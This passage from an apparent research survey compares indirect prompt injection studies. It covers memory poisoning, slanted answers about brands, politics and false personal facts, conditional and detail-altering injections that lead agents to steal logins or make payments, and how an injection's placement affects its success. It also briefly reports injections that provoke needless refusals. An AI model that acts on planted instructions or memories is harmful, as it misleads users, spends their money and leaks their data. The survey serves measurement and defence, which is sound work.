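| 100 US policy issues | 12% | 93% | 81 points |
| 100 pairs of electoral candidates | 12% | 99% | 87 points |

Policy issues had the lowest success rate but a larger rise than brands, because models seldom took the planted side on policy without an attack. The brand results were also so close to 100% that they had almost no room to go higher. The lower success rate on policy therefore may not mean that models resist political goals more.

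These rates depend heavily on the add-on. When Seo and colleagues removed the add-on's special rules for choosing and storing comments, DeepSeek V4 Flash took the planted side on 3% of policy questions, compared with 8% when its memory was clean. The comments alone, mixed in with ordinary ones, had no visible effect on the model's political answers.

GPT-5.5 was also more easily swayed on political topics when drafting emails than when summarising them. Planted comments supporting one side slanted half of its summaries of political emails. When it drafted emails for a user who had expressed no opinion, the drafts favoured the attacker's side at least 93% of the time in every category, from brands to politics.

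Opinions were also easier to plant than false claims about history. Seo and colleagues planted comments about 200 well-known conspiracy claims. The model's answers always matched comments that rejected a claim, but matched comments that supported one only 28% of the time. When they replaced the famous names with invented ones, that figure rose to 63%, which suggests that the model's existing knowledge had made the supporting comments less effective.

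### Effects on readers

A political attacker usually wants to change people's minds, and a few experiments have measured whether slanted answers do so. Chen and colleagues compared people who read manipulated answers with a control group, using a scale from 1 (strongly opposed) to 7 (strongly in favour). People who read answers favouring genetically modified organisms gave an average rating of 5.55, compared with 4.88 in the control group. Those who read answers opposing corporate income tax averaged 2.70, compared with 3.59, and those who read answers opposing medical aid in dying averaged 2.66, compared with 4.70. All three differences were statistically significant. *Topic-FlipRAG* (2025) also reports shifts in the intended direction among 54 students who read about vegetarianism and space colonisation.

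Gong and colleagues divided 81 students into three groups and tested their opinions of Joe Biden and the basketball player LeBron James. Students who asked a manipulated system four rounds of questions moved towards the attacker's position by an average of 23% of the scale on Biden and 24% on James. About half of them shifted in that direction, while opinions in the control group stayed largely stable. The similar shifts are no evidence that political opinions are harder to move, but the study tested only one politician.

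The third group had to judge whether anyone had manipulated the answers. Only 22% identified Biden as the target, and 7% identified James. Many others suspected manipulation but named the wrong target, so general suspicion gives readers limited protection.

These studies mostly measure opinions right after reading, and they don't show whether a person's existing politics changes the effect. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) is better designed to test whether it does. It randomly assigned people to a liberal, conservative or neutral model, recorded their opinions before and after at least three exchanges, and analysed Republicans and Democrats separately. The researchers set the bias themselves, so the experiment tests how a biased model affects its users, regardless of what caused the bias.

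## Brands, beliefs and false personal facts compared in one experiment

Most experiments cover either brands or politics. Each uses its own models, attack text and definition of success, so comparing success rates between experiments reveals little about which goals models adopt more readily. *Hidden in Memory*, which Pulipaka and colleagues presented at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, compares its five kinds of answer goal, from brand promotion to invented personal facts, under the same conditions.

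In the laptop case, the student would upload an article for a summary, and the article would cause the assistant to save a note that the student prefers Alder laptops. The note would still be there weeks later, when the student asks which laptop to buy.

### How the experiment works

Pulipaka and colleagues tested separately whether models save injected goals to memory and whether they use the saved goals. To measure the write rate, or how often models saved a goal, they put injected goals into 500 documents from 15 sources, including court cases, patents, computer code, earnings calls and emails. Of these goals, 211 were commercial, 196 political and 93 personal. Each model received a document and an ordinary question about it. In half of the trials, the model already had harmless memories of the user. In the main version of the test, the model saved memories by calling a tool. A judge model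 then checked whether the saved memory meant the same as the injected goal.

To measure the usage rate, they took 200 of the goals and started a new conversation for each, without the document but with a false memory of the goal in the model's context. They created each memory by asking the model directly to save the goal, instead of using memories planted by the attack, and kept the model's own wording. When a model refused, which happened for 32% of the goals with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 17% with GPT-5.4, they used a more compliant model's wording. The usage rate therefore measures how often a model acts on a false memory that is already in its context.

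The conversations had three to six turns. Half were goal-adjacent and half goal-distant. For the goal-adjacent half, Kimi K2.5 wrote the user's messages after seeing the injected goal, and another model removed any conversation that revealed the goal. The goal-distant half began with real questions from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and Kimi K2.5 wrote the follow-up questions.

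Kimi K2.5 also served as the judge. It rated the assistant's side of each conversation from 1 to 4:

| Rating | Influence of the injected goal |
|---|---|
| 1 | None, or almost none |
| 2 | One mild or brief sign |
| 3 | Several clear signs over more than one turn |
| 4 | The goal dominates the assistant's answers |

Pulipaka and colleagues instructed the judge to choose the lower rating when in doubt and to ignore anything the user said that happened to match the goal. They counted ratings of 2 to 4 as use.

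### Use by kind of goal

The test ran 200 conversations with each of six models, producing 1,200 ratings. The table shows the usage rate for each kind of goal, sorted by average.

| Model | Promote a brand | Invent a personal fact | Discredit a belief | Smear a competitor | Align with a belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 20% | 28% | 24% | 21% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34% | 23% | 29% | 28% | 21% |
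| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 51% | 29% | 30% | 23% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 49% | 51% | 45% | 33% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 33% | 42% | 49% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51% | 54% | 45% | 42% | 36% |
| Average | 41.5% | 40.0% | 35.7% | 33.8% | 28.0% |

None of the six models follows the average order exactly. Personal facts come first for four models, but fourth for GPT-5.5 and last for Gemini. Brands come first for Gemini and GPT-5.5, but fourth for GPT-5.4. The most consistent result is that aligning the user with a belief comes last for every model except Gemini.

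Models used the memories differently for each kind of goal. They often treated an invented health condition, religious practice or money problem as a real constraint and changed their advice to suit it. When a memory named a favourite brand, they sometimes recommended that brand unprompted, and when it described political beliefs, they sometimes adopted its framing.

Some of these uses are more serious than others. An assistant should consider a user's diabetes when planning meals, and it would do the same if its memory of the diabetes were false, so a high usage rate for personal facts may partly reflect ordinary helpfulness. The usage rate also counts a single passing mention of a brand the same as a whole conversation shaped by a false illness. Of the 429 conversations that counted as use, 316 had a rating of 3 or 4. Pulipaka and colleagues give this stricter count for each model but not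 for each kind of goal, so the kinds could rank differently under it.

The order also depends on how the goals are grouped. Brand promotion leads the table, where it is counted separately from smears, but when the two commercial goals form one group and the two political goals another, personal facts come first at 40%, followed by commercial goals at 38% and political goals at 32%.

### On-topic and off-topic conversations

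Usage depended far more on whether the conversation was on the same topic as the memory than on the kind of goal. Usage rates ranged from 42% to 85% in goal-adjacent conversations and from 0% to 6% in goal-distant ones. Of the 429 uses, 411 were in goal-adjacent conversations.

The published tables break use down by kind of goal and by topic, but not by both at once. Since so few uses were off topic, the counts still narrow the on-topic use of each kind to a small range. For example, Claude used 20 of its 39 false personal facts, and 20 of the 39 conversations were on topic. It used only two memories of any kind off topic, so at least 18 of the 20 uses were on topic. The next table applies the same reasoning to the other models. Its middle three columns cover only goal-adjacent conversations.

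| Model | All goal-adjacent | Commercial | Political | Personal facts | All goal-distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 43% | 35% | 55% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54% | 65% | 48% | 45% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 73–78% | 45–50% | 90–100% | 2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 78% | 73–85% | 60–73% | 75–100% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 93–100% | 75–83% | 50–65% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85% | 85–98% | 65–78% | 75–100% | 6% |

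The difference between on-topic and off-topic use is much too large to be due to chance. Even GPT-5.4, which has the smallest difference, used 42 of 100 on-topic (goal-adjacent) memories and none of 100 off-topic (goal-distant) ones. The 95% confidence intervals are about 32% to 52% and 0% to 4%.

The two sets of conversations also differed in style. For instance, blunt questions made up 16% of the goal-adjacent set and 2% of the goal-distant set. But such differences seem unlikely to produce a gap this large in all six models.

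A memory about a brand can also seem to influence an on-topic conversation when the assistant would have named the brand anyway. This is much less of a problem for invented personal facts, since an assistant is unlikely to guess that a user has been convicted of identity theft. Even if every off-topic use had involved a personal fact, models would still have used personal facts in 63% of the goal-adjacent conversations about them. So for personal facts at least, what the models would have said without the memory can't explain most of the effect of topic.

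The goal-distant half of the test follows up a concern raised in *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether assistants bring stored memories into conversations where they don't belong. *PersistBench* calls this "cross-domain leakage". In *Hidden in Memory*, false memories seldom leaked into ordinary conversations.

The overall usage rate of 36% therefore depends on the decision to make half of the conversations goal-adjacent. On average, models used 68.5% of memories on topic and 3% off topic. If only one conversation in ten were on topic, the expected rate would be

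$$0.1\times68.5\%+0.9\times3\%\approx10\%$$

Some goals would be relevant to a real user's questions more often than others. A preference for Alder laptops matters only when the student is shopping for a computer, while an invented debt could matter whenever the student asks about rent, travel or a large purchase. The test gave the goals similar shares of on-topic conversations, so it doesn't measure how much more often false personal facts would be relevant in real use.

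In five of the models, Pulipaka and colleagues also traced memories that the attack itself had planted, from the document to the final answer. When the model's context included every stored memory, the attack succeeded from start to finish in 41% to 80% of goal-adjacent cases and 0% to 5% of goal-distant ones. When a separate program chose which memories to show the model, the attack succeeded in at most 1% of goal-distant cases.

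### Personal facts are harder to plant

Personal facts had the second-highest rate of use, but models saved them less often than the other kinds of goal. The table gives the write rates for models that save memories with their own tool.

| Model | Commercial goals | Political goals | Personal facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.7% | 37.4% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.8% | 28.5% | 27.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.5% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
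| Kimi K2.6 | 36.4% | 37.4% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.6% | 16.3% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.0% | 53.2% | 48.5% |
| Average | 32.0% | 30.9% | 27.5% |

Personal facts have the lowest write rate for all six models, although GPT-5.5's three rates are within about one percentage point of each other. One possible reason is that many of the facts concern health, debt or criminal records, and the system prompt that Pulipaka and colleagues used for the GPT models discourages saving sensitive details. The other models also saved fewer personal facts, so that prompt can't be the whole explanation.

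These averages pool three attacks and five defence settings. With no defence, the strongest attack planted 499 of the 500 goals in GPT-5.5 and 497 in GPT-5.4, so its success rate could hardly differ between kinds of goal. The seven-point gap between commercial goals and personal facts on GPT-5.4 must come mostly from the weaker attacks and the runs with defences.

An attacker with a strong method and an undefended target would therefore gain little by avoiding personal facts. The order also does not hold when a separate program decides what to save. In that version, Claude had a higher write rate for personal facts than for brands or beliefs.

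Pulipaka and colleagues publish start-to-finish rates only for all five kinds of goal combined, so we can't tell whether the higher usage rate for personal facts makes up for the lower write rate. Multiplying the write rates by the usage rates wouldn't give a start-to-finish rate for each kind, because the usage test had no defences and included goals that some models would have refused to save.

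### How reliable the ranking is

Each percentage in the first usage table comes from 38 to 43 conversations, so a usage rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. For the difference between two kinds of goal for the same model, the margin is about 21 points, and most of the differences in the table are smaller than that.

The largest of the 60 possible gaps is for Claude, which used 51% of personal facts but 23% of the beliefs it was supposed to attribute to the user. If there were no real differences, a single comparison would produce a gap this unusual about 1% of the time, but 60 independent comparisons would produce at least one about 45% of the time.

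Averaging over six models reduces the margin of error, but only partly, because every model received the same 200 goals and conversations. If all the conversations were independent, the 13.5-point gap between promoting a brand and aligning the user with a belief would have a margin of about 8 points and would be statistically significant. In the worst case, where all six models react to each conversation in the same way, the margin is about 21 points, which is larger than the gap. The true margin is somewhere between the two. For the same reason, the fact that belief alignment ranked last in five models is weaker evidence than the same result from five separate experiments would be.

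The mix of on-topic and off-topic conversations could also explain some of the order. Pulipaka and colleagues report that 40 commercial conversations were goal-adjacent, but not how many of those involved promoting a brand and how many involved a smear. If the split were 22 to 18, both kinds could have the same on-topic usage rate and still show about the gap in the table. The same split between discrediting a belief and aligning with one would also explain the gap between those two. Assigning the goals at random would often produce splits at least this uneven.

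Comparing all the commercial goals with all the political goals avoids this problem, because each group had 40 goal-adjacent conversations. Averaged over the six models, the on-topic usage rate was 11 to 23 points higher for commercial goals. Five models certainly used commercial goals more often than political ones, and the sixth, Kimi, used them at least as often. This comparison is better evidence than the order of the five separate kinds, but sampling error could still account for much of the gap.

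Other features of the test may also have favoured commercial goals:

- Pulipaka and colleagues report no baseline rate. One of their goals says that the user prefers KitchenAid stand mixers, and an assistant might well recommend KitchenAid to somebody asking about mixers anyway. Removing such cases would probably lower the rate for brands more than the rate for personal facts, which could put personal facts first.
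- Brand names are easier to spot than a political slant. Suppose models used both kinds of memory in 44% of conversations, and the judge recognised 95% of the uses involving a brand but only 64% of those involving a belief. The measured rates would be about 42% and 28%, close to the highest and lowest averages in the table. The researchers had only 50 human ratings with which to calibrate the judge, or about ten for each kind of goal if they were evenly spread, which is too few to rule this out.
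- The wording of the memories varied. The researchers rewrote some of the goals to make a memory system more likely to retrieve them. Among the published examples, one brand goal became a claim that Samsung refrigerators are better than their rivals, with no mention of the user. A model may treat a claim about a product differently from a note about what the user likes.

Other experiments don't settle the order either. The comments that Seo and colleagues planted shifted answers about policies and electoral candidates slightly more than answers about brands, but the two set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison.

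Results for brands alone can also vary widely between set-ups. In *Hidden in Memory*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used brand memories somewhat more often than GPT-5.5 (44% against 34%). Gadgil and colleagues found a large difference in the opposite direction when they compared GPT-5.5 with two other Claude models. They planted a rule about personal finance in an agent's standing-instructions file, then had a user ask how to manage everyday spending. In ten trials, GPT-5.5 recommended the attacker's brand every time in the first follow-up session and nine times in the second. Claude Haiku recommended it once in the first session and never in the second, and Claude Opus never did. Both Claude models recognised the attack. A rule that tells the agent what to recommend is easier to recognise as an attack than a note about the user's taste, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

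The evidence therefore strongly supports both the effect of topic and the finding that models use all five kinds of false memory fairly often. Models probably also used commercial memories more than political ones in this test, though the subject of the goals may not be the reason. The evidence doesn't establish whether models use memories about brands or personal facts most often, whether smears work better than attacks on a belief, or whether aligning the user with a belief is the hardest goal to achieve.

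Settling these questions would require testing more goals, not just more models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 13.5 points between promoting a brand and aligning with a belief, a tester would need about 190 conversations of each kind with one model, each with a different goal. Using only goal-adjacent conversations would reduce that number, because the injected goal has almost no effect in the other half of the test. Detecting a gap of 1.5 points, the difference between brands and personal facts, would take about 17,000 conversations of each kind.

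## Redirected answers compared with redirected actions

An injection that gets the student's assistant to recommend an Alder changes only an answer, while one that gets it to order an Alder spends the student's money. Security researchers often focus on actions. *PlanGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, excludes manipulated text from its scope because it considers unauthorised actions, such as deleting files or transferring funds, much more likely to cause irreversible damage. In the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), attackers tried to cause a harmful action in all 41 scenarios.

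The evidence suggests that models that resist taking harmful actions often still give slanted answers, so a low success rate in tests like these offers little reassurance about laptop advice.

### Injections from real web pages, before and after revision

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, tested both kinds of goal on the same agents. Most of their injections came from pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They left the injections unchanged but replaced private details in the surrounding pages with fictional ones. They gave seven agents 1,024 tasks in a sandbox, an isolated test system with its own files, email, messages and memory.

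The first attempt at each task used the injection exactly as it appeared on the web. If it failed, other models revised it based on what the agent had done, and this repeated until the attack succeeded or reached 64 attempts. The revisions could change the injection's wording, format and position, but not the attacker's goal or the user's task. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Agent | Original injection | Revised, all goals | Revised, answer-only | Revised, state-changing |
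|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

The original injections were a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could achieve. They worked less often on Kimi K2 than on Sonnet 5, but the revised injections worked about three times as often on Kimi. Better wording may not explain the whole increase, because the attacker also got up to 63 extra tries with the revised injections.

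All seven agents were more vulnerable to answer-only goals than to state-changing ones. The gap was 53 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 33 for Sonnet 5, but under seven for DeepSeek and Kimi, which adopted nearly every injected goal. Injections against Sonnet 5 succeeded 41% of the time with answer-only goals and 8% with state-changing ones, so testing it only on state-changing goals would understate its vulnerability.

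### What counts as answer-only

Chen, Zhang and colleagues label each injection by whether its goal needs "action tools beyond reading", and they check for success in the agent's final answer, the state of the sandbox, or both. They don't formally define an answer-only goal, but their method implies that it is one the agent can meet just by what it writes. The published percentages are consistent with 700 answer-only tasks and 291 state-changing ones. The other 33 may have needed both an answer and an action. The two groups are large enough that chance can't explain the gaps between them for Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5.

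The answer-only group is much broader than slanted advice, so the 40.6% is not the rate at which Sonnet 5 would promote an Alder. In the full benchmark of 38,675 injections, about 34% aim to disrupt the user's task and only 3% aim to spread misinformation, a total of 37%. But answer-only goals make up 68% of the 1,024 tasks. If the tasks have the same mix as the benchmark, nearly half of the answer-only goals must come from other categories, such as data theft, since an agent can leak private data in its reply without using any tool.

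The two kinds of goal also had different checks, with a program inspecting the sandbox for changes and a model judging the answers. Even rare mistakes by the judge add up over 64 attempts. If its mistakes were independent, a judge that wrongly passed 0.8% of failed answers would report a success rate of about 40% against a model that never adopted the injected goal. Chen, Zhang and colleagues required their judge to quote the words that met the goal, which should prevent many such mistakes. A tester who repeats the experiment should still read a sample of the answers the judge passed.

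State-changing goals may also be harder to complete, because the agent has to choose the right tool and fill in the right details. But Kimi K2 completed 91% of them, so most were achievable. Sonnet 5's much lower rate is more likely due to resistance than to a lack of skill.

### Actions planted in memory

The memory experiment by Pulipaka and colleagues included 200 action goals as well as the 500 answer goals about brands, beliefs and personal facts. The next table compares the two sets. The write rates are for the strongest attack tested, with no defence, on models that save memories with their own tool, and the usage rates are for goal-adjacent tasks.

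| Model | Answer goals saved | Action goals saved | Answer goals used | Action goals used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

Every model saved fewer action goals than answer goals, and the difference was very large for Claude. Some of the gap may come from the attack text, which Pulipaka and colleagues developed using only answer goals. Among the action goals, sabotage of the user's work was one of the easiest kinds to plant. Data leaks were among the hardest, along with goals that used openly malicious methods, such as downloading and running an unknown program.

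Once the goals were in memory, the order changed for some models. GPT-5.4 used action goals about twice as often as answer goals, and GPT-5.5 used them 25 percentage points more often. Each usage rate comes from 100 tasks, so both differences are much larger than chance would likely produce. The differences for the other four models are small enough to be chance, and two of those models used answer goals more often.

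The order can reverse because the model faces a different decision at each stage. Suppose an article tells the student's assistant to remember that she wants every finished essay sent to an unfamiliar address. When the assistant reads the article, it has evidence that the instruction comes from a stranger and is unrelated to the summary she requested. Weeks later, when she asks for help finishing an essay, the same sentence is in her memory file and looks like one of her working habits. Pulipaka and colleagues use the term "contextual assimilation" for cases where the agent treats the planted memory as useful background and follows it while appearing to do what the user asked. A working habit also specifies the agent's next action, whereas an agent that reads a note that she likes Alder laptops can still recommend something else.

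Scoring may also explain part of the reversal, because the judge counted attempted actions as use but gave answers the lower rating when in doubt.

Agents also acted on action memories more often in unrelated ("goal-distant") tasks, doing so in 6% to 17% of them, compared with 0% to 6% for answer memories. One likely reason is that many of the action goals were standing rules about all finished files or all exports, which can apply to almost any task.

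The usage tests placed the memories directly in the agent's memory file, so they don't show how often an attack would work from start to finish. When Pulipaka and colleagues asked Claude to save the action goals, it refused 43.5% of them, so its 60% usage rate includes many memories that it wouldn't have saved even at a user's request. The researchers also followed attacks through all the stages, with a separate program choosing which memories to show the model. Across models, goal-adjacent success then ranged from 41% to 74% for answer goals and from 3% to 66% for action goals.

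Models also differ in which goals they refuse. Claude refused only 7% of the answer goals. DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern, refusing 32% of the answer goals and 0.5% of the action goals. How often DeepSeek refuses to save a false belief is therefore a poor guide to how it treats a harmful rule.

### Different harmful actions, different models

Harmful actions are too varied for a single success rate to describe them all. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) studied conditional injections, which take effect only when a condition is met, such as the user saying "thanks". They wrote 896 pairs of injections. The two injections in each pair had the same goal and appeared in the same document, but one called for immediate action and the other set a condition. They ran seven models on two-turn tasks in AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking,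 travel, Slack and office tools. An attack succeeded if the agent made the tool call the goal required and the environment carried it out.

On average, the immediate version succeeded in 2.4% of trials and the conditional one in 16.5%. Grok-4.20 never followed the immediate version but followed the conditional one in 34.2% of trials. A model that refuses a harmful action in one form may therefore carry it out in another. The pattern was similar in nine commercial assistants, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. For each assistant, conditional injections succeeded in 43% to 83% of trials and immediate ones in at most 3%, though each rate comes from only 30 trials.

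The next table gives the conditional version's success rate for nine families of goals. It leaves out two Qwen models, whose overall rate was 2.1%.

| Goal | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Grok-4.20 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal login details | 83% | 54% | 34% | 18% | 2% |
| Let an outsider into Slack | 58% | 75% | 47% | 17% | 15% |
| Commit financial fraud | 10% | 42% | 36% | 38% | 25% |
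| Make other unauthorised payments | 2% | 30% | 24% | 23% | 7% |
| Send phishing emails | 5% | 14% | 37% | 34% | 9% |
| Leak data | 5% | 13% | 22% | 15% | 6% |
| Intercept email | 4% | 6% | 27% | 0% | 1% |
| Delete emails or files | 0% | 0% | 16% | 21% | 11% |
| Make unwanted bookings | 0% | 0% | 64% | 8% | 41% |

The goal that succeeds most often varies by model. Unwanted bookings succeeded more often than any other goal on Grok and GPT-4.1 but never on either Llama model. Login theft was the most successful goal on the smaller Llama model and one of the least successful on GPT-4.1. Each success rate comes from about 100 trials, so its margin of error is at most 10 percentage points, and many of these differences are far larger.

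Differences in the goal may not explain those contrasts. Szczepaniak and colleagues divided the nine families among the four sets of tools, so the tools and the injection's location often changed along with the goal. For example, all the booking attacks were in hotel reviews, while the login attacks were on web pages that the agent opened while working in Slack. A model might resist bookings in general, or it might just give little weight to hotel reviews. Every goal also required a tool call, so the study didn't test whether an injection would make the same models slant an answer.

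### Actions the user asked for, with a detail changed

Some injections leave the agent's assigned task in place. Suppose the student tells her assistant to buy a particular Alder, and the seller's page contains a false statement that every order must include a £60 warranty. The assistant buys the right laptop but pays £60 too much. This is a state-changing attack, but it works much like a slanted answer because it alters one detail of a legitimate task.

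Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) built 90 cases of this sort in *Beyond Instruction Override*. In one, a buyer submits evidence for a refund of $1,074.99 when the order record allows $899.99. In 52 cases, the harm was a wrong action or value, such as an amount or an access level. In the other 38, the harm was in text the agent wrote, such as an email or a note. To separate these attacks from ordinary false claims, the researchers wrote user requests that specified which source should settle the matter. They counted a seller's claim as an injection only if it was meant to influence a decision the seller had no authority to make.

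Each case has several injections designed to produce the same harmful result by different means. The averages below cover five models with no defence.

| What the injection does | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| States a false rule for making the decision | 21.2% |
| Misstates which options are available | 19.0% |
| Misstates the current facts | 18.6% |
| States the outcome the agent should pursue | 15.0% |
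| Misstates what will happen after an action | 13.7% |
| Misstates what a figure or record means | 12.4% |

Of the six types of injection, stating the desired outcome is the most similar to the commands in most earlier tests, but three of the other five worked better. Models also noticed it more often. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted an injection that stated the outcome, it explicitly pointed out the manipulation 69% of the time, more often than for any other type. A test that uses only plain commands may therefore make a model look safer than it is, even if the tester cares only about actions.

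An agent can carry out an attacker's goal and still finish the user's task, so a completed task doesn't show that the attack failed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues reran their revised attacks on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with a detector screening the pages. In 182 of the 194 state-changing attacks that still succeeded, the agent also finished the user's task. The detector lowered the attack success rate from 82% to 67% for state-changing goals, but only from 98% to 91% for answer-only goals.

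### Testing both kinds of goal

A low rate of harmful actions is weak evidence about whether injections can slant a model's answers. Caution can even make a model easier to redirect into refusing legitimate work. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) studies injections that cause such refusals, for instance by making a harmless request look dangerous. It reports that a caution-first approach backfired most in models that had been robust at baseline. A test that counted only harmful actions would score these refusals as safe behaviour.

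A model's answers are just as weak a guide to its actions. In conversation, GPT-5.4 appeared the most resistant of the six models, using fewer than half of the on-topic memories about brands, beliefs and personal facts. But it acted on 83% of the on-topic memories that called for an action.

A tester can compare the two kinds of goal fairly by writing pairs of injections that appear in the same position and differ only in the final step. One asks the assistant to recommend the Alder, and the other asks it to put the Alder in the basket. Both versions need a clean run without the injection, the same number of attempts and an agent with a working basket. If the first succeeded on 80 of 200 shopping requests, and the second on only 30 of the 200, all among those 80, the difference would be 25 percentage points, give or take about 6.

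The tester should run the pairs with two kinds of user request, because the request determines what the assistant may do. If the student asks only for advice, filling the basket goes beyond her request, and a careful assistant has a reason to stop. If she asks the assistant to choose a laptop and put it in the basket, that action is authorised. The attacker then needs only to influence the choice, and the assistant's resistance to unauthorised actions doesn't protect the student.

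## How placement changes success

The instruction to recommend the Alder laptop could sit in the first line of a review, in a comment below it, in the seller's profile or in the assistant's own memory. Its placement affects whether the model reads it and what the model does after reading it. Most published success rates combine these two effects, which helps explain why studies disagree about where an injection works best.

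### Position in a text

When a model receives a whole document at once, a short injection tends to work better near the end than at the start. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LongPIBench* with documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, 100 documents for each of four tasks. The injected text posed as a message from someone in charge, such as a conference organiser or a senior engineer. The goal stayed the same within each row of the table.

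| Task and injected goal | No injection | Front | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review a paper: give it a top rating | 3% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Screen a CV: pass the candidate | 7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Summarise emails: include the attacker's link | 0% | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Review code: approve the change | 13% | 53% | 85% | 87% |

Position had a large effect only in code review, where moving the injection from the first line to the middle of the code raised success by 32 percentage points, give or take about 12. The nine-point rise for emails could be due to chance, and the CV attack worked every time, so it can't show whether position matters. Some of the differences may come from the part of the document that held the injection rather than how far down it was, because the "end" of a CV was a footnote and the "middle" of an email thread was inside an attachment.

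The position results cover a single older model. The same style of attack had an average success rate of 61% across the four tasks on the much newer GPT-5.6. Long documents are therefore still a weak point, but the best position for an injection may be different on GPT-5.6.

The amount of surrounding text can matter more than the injection's position. Liu and colleagues asked models to review a paper's abstract, the abstract plus two sections, and the full paper. With no defence, the attack succeeded at least 92% of the time at every length. Against MetaSecAlign 8B, a version of the same Llama model with extra training to resist injections, it succeeded on none of the abstracts and 2% of the medium-length texts. The study reports 78% for full papers, but that figure matches the average over all four tasks, and another table gives 100% for paper reviews alone. With either figure, testing only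 the shorter texts would have made the model seem almost immune.

*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Laya, a different kind of model. Laya reads a text and a list of options, such as "positive", "neutral" and "negative", and returns a probability for each option without writing anything. Khan and P inserted one short sentence, a fake answer naming the option the attacker wanted, and counted how often Laya switched to that option on items it had previously classified correctly. Laya switched 35% of the time when the sentence was at the start of the text, 46% when it was in the middle and 51% when it was at the end. For a version of Laya they had trained further, the rates were 12%, 24% and 30%. Each model was tested on more than 400 items, so chance can't explain the difference between start and end.

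In another of Khan and P's tests, a 300-word passage that kept naming the attacker's option and quoting its description succeeded on 50% of items when it came before the real text and 14% when it came after. Laya reads at most 512 tokens, and Khan and P suggest that a long passage at the front may push some of the real text past that limit, though they didn't test this. Repetition alone didn't help the attacker, since eight copies of the short sentence worked less often than one.

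### Order in an agent's work

An agent reads its material in stages and may stop before it reaches the injection. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, tested a GPT-4o-mini agent on 20 office tasks. Each task had a planned sequence of three tools, such as a file search, a file reader and a note writer. In each trial, Rashidi added an injection to one tool's output and checked whether the agent carried out the attacker's action. "Depth" is that tool's position in the sequence.

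| Depth of the injection | Trials in which the agent got that far | Trials in which it obeyed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 2 | 7 of 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 3 | 7 of 20 | 2 | 10% |
| 4 | 4 of 20 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 of 20 | 0 | 0% |

Here the earliest position was by far the most successful, but mainly because the agent often finished early. Asked about this week's meetings, for instance, it looked at the calendar and answered, without ever opening the contact list that held the injection. The success rate is a product of two rates:

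$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{reaches it}) \times P(\text{obeys it, having reached it})$$

At depth 1, the agent encountered the injection in 90% of trials and obeyed it in 67% of those, for a success rate of 60%. At depth 2, it encountered the injection in only 35% of trials. If it had obeyed at the same rate, the injection would have succeeded in about 23% of trials, close to the 20% that Rashidi measured. Almost all of the drop from 60% to 20% therefore comes from the agent encountering the injection less often.

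Rashidi also suggests that an agent grows more resistant as it settles into a task, because the share of agents that obeyed after reaching the injection fell from 67% at depth 1 to 29% at depth 3. But the depth 3 figure is two trials out of seven, and with 18 trials at depth 1, a gap this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. In one of those two trials, the agent called the third tool first, so the injection was the first thing it read. The zeros at depths 4 and 5 are even weaker evidence, because no task needed a fourth tool.

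Whether the agent needs the tool's output may predict success better than depth does. All four successes at depth 2 came from tasks where the second tool returned something essential, such as the contents of a file. In the four file tasks, the attack worked twice at depth 1 and three times at depth 2. Raising the limit on the agent's steps from three to seven made almost no difference, because agents stopped once they had their answer.

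A model can also get a perfect score partly because it never saw some of the injections. Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed an injection in these tests, but at depth 1 it answered nine of the 20 requests without using a tool, so it can have resisted at most 11 injections. With no successes in 11 trials, the injections' true success rate could still be as high as 26%. Similarly, the shopping agent did worse at resisting when Wang, Li and colleagues started it at the injected text.

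### Parts of a page

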